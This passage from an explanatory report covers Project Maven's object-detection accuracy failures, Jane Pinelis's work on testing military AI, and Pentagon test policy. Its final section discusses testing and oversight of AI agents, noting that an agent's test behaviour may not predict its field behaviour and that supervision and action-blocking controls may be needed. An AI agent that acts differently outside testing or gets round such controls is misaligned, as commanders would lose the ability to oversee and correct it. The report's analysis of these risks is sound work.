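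Pinelis joined Maven after the December 2017 trials. Kraus writes that the software improved during 2018 and spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Part of that expansion probably happened while she was there, but he gives no accuracy figures for it.

Later moves to new places caused worse failures. Once the models worked well enough in the desert, Maven's users tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. She did not give a date, so this may have happened during or after Pinelis's time at Maven.

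The failures in Ukraine came after Pinelis left in January 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the models could not recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The team collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had vendors retrain the models. The scores recovered, but this took time that an army may not have in the first days of a war.

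The models also could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage. A test set that labelled both as "tank" would not have exposed this problem, however many images it contained.

A comparison between people and Maven appeared in 2024, but this report has only a second-hand account of it. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, attributes the figures to Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed closer to 60 percent, and only 30 percent in snow. York does not report how many images were used, how often soldiers or Maven saw a tank that was not there, or how well soldiers did in snow. The figures therefore suggest that Maven was behind people overall, but they do not show the size of the gap in snow. The comparison may share sources with Manson's account of Ukraine,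 since she reports for Bloomberg.

### More targets, but how accurate?

The most recent evidence on accuracy concerns ships. In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models to detect them. Officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Gen. Dan Caine, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. A demonstration on one type of ship is weak evidence of how often a model confuses it with others. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. On drone boats with a single camera, a splash of seawater on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship, which more pictures of destroyers will not fix.

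Figures for the number of targets are far more impressive. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had then raised it to 5,000. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000.

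These figures measure speed and productivity, and don't show that the vision models became more accurate. Much of the gain probably comes from putting maps, sensor data and strike planning in one place. Lowering the confidence threshold would also produce more detections, but usually with lower precision. People are supposed to check Maven's detections before a strike, so a wrong detection need not lead to a strike on the wrong target. But the number of targets struck doesn't show how many wrong detections they caught or missed.

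## What lessons has Pinelis drawn in public, and what became of them?

Since leaving Maven in January 2020, Pinelis has spoken about testing military AI at conferences, at Pentagon press briefings and on a podcast. The advice in the press reports and slides from these talks is general. She gave it while working in later jobs, and none of it refers to a particular episode at Maven. Much of it fits what happened there, but that doesn't show that she learned it there.

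### Building a test office

At the JAIC, Pinelis's team was responsible for testing every AI product the centre made. According to Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team*, she told a government conference in August 2020 that testers gave developers feedback on an algorithm until it was good enough, then moved on to integration, operational and human-machine tests.

The JAIC had bought a couple of test harnesses for the early stage. A vendor could submit a model, see how it scored, improve it and submit it again. The JAIC used its first harness for a logistics project and planned to open it to testers across the Defense Department.

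According to the National Academies, the JAIC's test division refined Maven's procedures and practices. The committee does not list them, but both offices scored vendors' models automatically on stored data, then tested them inside a larger system and with users. Pinelis's 2021 slides credit the harness work partly to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Air Force and Army research laboratories, all of which had helped Maven. The main change was scale, since Maven's testers served one project and the JAIC wanted to serve the whole department. As at Maven, quick resubmission created a risk that vendors would fit their models to the test. Neither Route Fifty nor the JAIC explains how Pinelis's team guarded against this.

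Many defence offices had no AI testers of their own. In February 2021, Pinelis said that the JAIC would sign a contract with several companies to provide "the entire spectrum of support" to any such office (Edwards, 2021). By October, her slides described what was apparently the same plan as a blanket purchase agreement, which lets an office order work without negotiating a new contract each time. The agreement covered preparing test data, independently checking systems and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This would make outside testing easier to get, but not necessarily independent, because a tester has a reason to please the office building the system if that office also chooses and pays the tester.

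Pinelis also had to test AI products against the five ethical principles the department had adopted in February 2020. She said her team had to translate these "very qualitative" requirements into something quantifiable for each product. One principle is that a system should be governable, so a tester might measure how long an operator takes to notice unwanted behaviour and stop it. She expected that until the department had learned to test for these principles, it would do little with AI beyond making tedious work more efficient. This proved too hopeful, as Maven's models went on to support targeting. Meanwhile, an official from the operational testing office told the National Academies committee that the department was "not where we need to be" even on machine learning.

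In October 2020 she joined a panel at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center reported her saying that designers of tools to help people must also "consider how the humans might behave". She also appeared at two Pentagon press briefings, in September 2020 and June 2021. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020) covers the first but quotes only the acting director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference* (2021) is a video of the second.

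### Testing what nobody can test completely

Pinelis (2021) made her fullest public argument in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, the slides for an online talk to systems engineers on 29 October 2021. She wrote that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system will operate, and that generalising from the results is "difficult to impossible".

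If ten conditions, such as light, altitude and terrain, affect a detector and each has four settings, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A programme that tests 1,000 of them covers less than 0.1 percent.

Aircraft testers also face a large number of possible conditions. They test a few well-spaced points and estimate the results between them, using the kind of statistical design Pinelis had worked on before Maven. This method assumes that similar conditions produce similar results, but a small change in a machine-learning model's input sometimes changes its output completely. "Impossible" is still too strong as a general rule, because a model's score on one desert road helps predict its score on the next. It is much less useful for predicting the model's score in a jungle, as Maven's users found when they took their models to the Philippines.

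Pinelis's response was to test a system from "cradle to grave", because both the model and its surroundings keep changing. She also proposed what she called tactical testing, which means small, frequent tests in different settings and against different threats. Each test would stress one part of the mission, and together they would build towards the full operational test. For a drone model, testers might try video shot at dusk one week and decoy vehicles the next, then ask a few analysts to use the model on a busy shift.

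Small tests find faults while they are still easy to fix, but their results are hard to combine. If developers change the model after each test, five tests of five versions don't amount to one large test of the latest. Each small test also has a wide margin of error, especially if its video comes from only a few flights. And some faults appear only when everything happens at once, so tactical tests can prepare for the full operational test but can't replace it.

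Even a large test can miss a rare catastrophic failure. If a system completes 300 independent trials without one, its true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That limit also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. In her slides, Pinelis therefore calls for "graceful" failures, meaning that a system should do limited harm when it fails in a way nobody foresaw. For example, a detector that encounters snow for the first time might warn the analyst that the scene is unfamiliar instead of drawing high-confidence boxes around snowdrifts.

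This advice is sensible but hard to follow. The detector can give that warning only if it can identify the scene as unfamiliar, and models often assign high confidence to wrong detections in such scenes. A more dependable safeguard is to limit what the system can do by itself, so that a wrong detection cannot lead to a strike without other evidence.

### Trust that fits the evidence

According to the same slides, people can trust a system too much and use it where it doesn't work, or trust it too little and ignore it where it does. The officer who accepted Maven's detections one after another may have trusted them too much. The analysts in Somalia who switched off the first models probably didn't trust them too little, because those models were poor, but refusing to switch them back on after they had improved would have shown too little trust.

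More trust is therefore not always better. Pinelis prefers the term "justified confidence", by which she means trust that rests on evidence and that testers can measure and calibrate. Calibrating trust means matching it to the model's performance. With the invented model that finds 80 percent of vehicles by day and 40 percent at dusk, a well-calibrated analyst would rely on the model's boxes at noon and search the screen himself at dusk. A tester can check this by recording when analysts accept the model's output and comparing their choices with the right answers. Asking analysts in a questionnaire whether they trust the model would not be enough.

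In January 2022, the JAIC put Pinelis in charge of AI assurance, a new post that combined testing with ethics policy. She split her time between it and the Applied Physics Laboratory. In a statement in DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’*, she said that a soldier needs different evidence to trust a system than an acquisition official or an international ally does. She also wanted to use mathematical reasoning and logical argument, as well as test scores, to show that a system was trustworthy.

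She did not spell out the differences, but the drone model offers likely examples. The soldier needs to know that it misses most vehicles at dusk, and what a failure looks like on the screen. An average score helps him little during a mission. The official must decide whether to pay for the model, so a comparison with a rival on the same withheld video matters more. An ally may need to know whether the model works with its own equipment and complies with its own laws, and may not have permission to see the classified video behind the scores.

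Tailoring evidence in this way risks telling each audience only what will persuade it. An official should not see only the average result when the soldier learns about the weakness at dusk. Each audience can receive a different summary, but all the summaries need to come from the same results and include the limits that matter to each reader.

### Is thorough testing too slow?

Speed was part of Cukor's case for fielding Maven's models early, and others have worried that testing could hinder innovation. Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, asked at the CSET panel whether the department could meet high standards in a way that promoted innovation "as opposed to stifling it through the process".

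Pinelis accepted part of the objection. MeriTalk (2020) reported that in August 2020 she called for "testing at the speed of relevance" and said testers must not take so long that a system becomes irrelevant to the people who need it. She proposed automating tests and running them alongside development. Early testing can save time overall because developers can fix a fault before they build more software on it.

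By 2021 she was making a bolder claim, that testing offers an "asymmetric advantage", one that a rival can't easily match. She argued that the department did not have to be the fastest if it developed AI "fast enough and better". The faulty Maven update of 2019–2020 supports her argument, because users got a better model by waiting. An army that fielded every update immediately would sometimes replace a good model with a worse one.

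However, her slides contain no evidence that better-tested AI has given one military an edge over another, and they do not define "fast enough". An automated harness can score a model in hours once the labelled video exists, but it cannot shorten the weeks needed to film a new region, label the footage and find analysts for a realistic trial. Tests on new footage and trials with analysts may matter most in an urgent operation.

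Two suggestions from a discussion covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine would help answer the objection. Shanahan, who expects wartime updates to arrive within hours or days, proposed training some members of ordinary units to test AI themselves, so that updates need not go back to a central test site. Josh Wallin argued for matching the effort to the risk, since software for personnel records does not need the same tests as a weapon. Pinelis's slides likewise describe a JAIC process in which testers scale each step to the mission. Her reply is strongest when it includes this scaling, because it then allows quick tests where errors would do little harm and delays where they could kill someone.

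### From slides to official guidance

In 2021 Pinelis expected the new methods to spread across the department within about two years, but it took longer. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the operational testing office had still not published department-wide guidance on AI, and recommended that the Air Force use the CDAO's frameworks in the meantime. The CDAO had absorbed the JAIC, and Pinelis was its first chief of AI assurance, according to CSIS. She had returned to the Applied Physics Laboratory by August 2023, when she discussed AI assurance on the podcast ChinaTalk (2023).

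In February 2025, much of this thinking became official advice in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. It summarises the CDAO frameworks, which have the same four parts as the JAIC's: the model, its integration, its users and its operation in a mission. The section on users keeps the scheme from her slides, which sorts users' needs by whether they are observing, deciding or acting. The guidebook clearly draws on her office's work, though many other people and organisations also worked on the frameworks.

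The guidebook also supports most of her specific claims. The department accepts that test results for AI generalise poorly, and it wants testing to start early and continue after fielding. It suggests releasing a system to a few users first and setting in advance the performance thresholds that trigger action if the system gets worse. It defines calibrated trust as reliance that matches performance, and tells testers to use representative troops, not engineers or specially chosen crews, when they check the quality of training.

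This is agreement among experts, which is weaker than proof that the methods work. The department also acknowledges that AI systems need more testing than traditional ones, and that many programmes lack the time, money or staff for it. It says simulations were not yet ready for realistic mission tests of AI, and testers had no ready-made way to measure emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only when parts of a system interact. Standard contract language on data may not cover the data a vendor used to train and test its model, so an office could buy a model without the right to inspect that data.

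### Fewer testers

Three months after the guidebook came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to eliminate every function that the law did not require. The order cut the office's staff by 74 percent and its budget by almost 80 percent, according to a statement from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), who opposed the cuts.

DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* sets out a plan to combine different kinds of testing, avoid repeating work and collect data throughout a system's life. The plan resembles Pinelis's cradle-to-grave testing, but the data would include contractors' own tests, which Maven's team had refused to rely on. With far fewer people, the office will find it harder to check what contractors send. Amy Henninger, who became its director in March 2026, had promised in her confirmation statement to press for speed and automation. These may help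 with scoring but not with judging whether a test was realistic.

After the cuts, Pinelis spoke on a conference panel with Missy Cummings, who warned that people would die if the Pentagon did not rebuild its ability to test. AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E* does not report Pinelis's view of the cuts. She called for the government to enforce testing policies and for early, frequent and repeatable tests. She also wanted better simulations, including some that mix real troops and equipment with simulated ones, and places to store test data. She had asked for largely the same things in 2021.

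### When the system is an agent

In June 2026 the Defense Department, by then calling itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. It will use AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

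Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that promise may be hard to keep with current methods. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents. Testers assume, for instance, that they can say in advance what a system might do and what information it will receive, that it will behave the same way next month, that tests of its parts predict how the whole will behave, and that a person can supervise it.

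An agent's errors can build up, unlike a detector's. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 30-step task without an error only about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰). The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a wrong answer at one step becomes the input to the next. An agent with a memory also changes as it works, even if nobody updates its software, so a test result can go out of date without anyone noticing.

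Richard and colleagues also use the term justified confidence, and break it into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For a Maven detector, the claim might be that the model will find 70 percent of vehicles, and the evidence might be a recall of 0.72 on test video. The argument is that the test video resembles what the drones will film. Under domain shift, that argument fails even though the score is still correct. Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is again the weak part with agents, because an agent's behavior in a test is a poor guide to its behavior in the field.

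Their paper reviews methods and did not test a military agent. It also excludes traditional machine learning, so it does not show that the tests used on Maven's detectors have stopped working. It suggests that a test harness like the JAIC's would be inadequate for agents, since stored data cannot react to what an agent does. Pinelis's 2021 slides had already distinguished between deciding what something is, how to do a task and which goals to pursue. An agent may make all three kinds of decision, while a detector only decides what something is.

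The authors think testers can still support narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature. Testers could approve an agent for a limited set of tasks and conditions, judge every step it takes as well as its final answer, and repeat tests to measure how much its behaviour varies. Software could block actions the agent must never take. Where evidence is still lacking, the authors want a named person to take responsibility for the remaining risk and the approval to expire under set conditions. For Agent Network, that would mean deciding repeatedly whether to keep using it, so testers would have to keep monitoring it long after commanders had started to rely on it.
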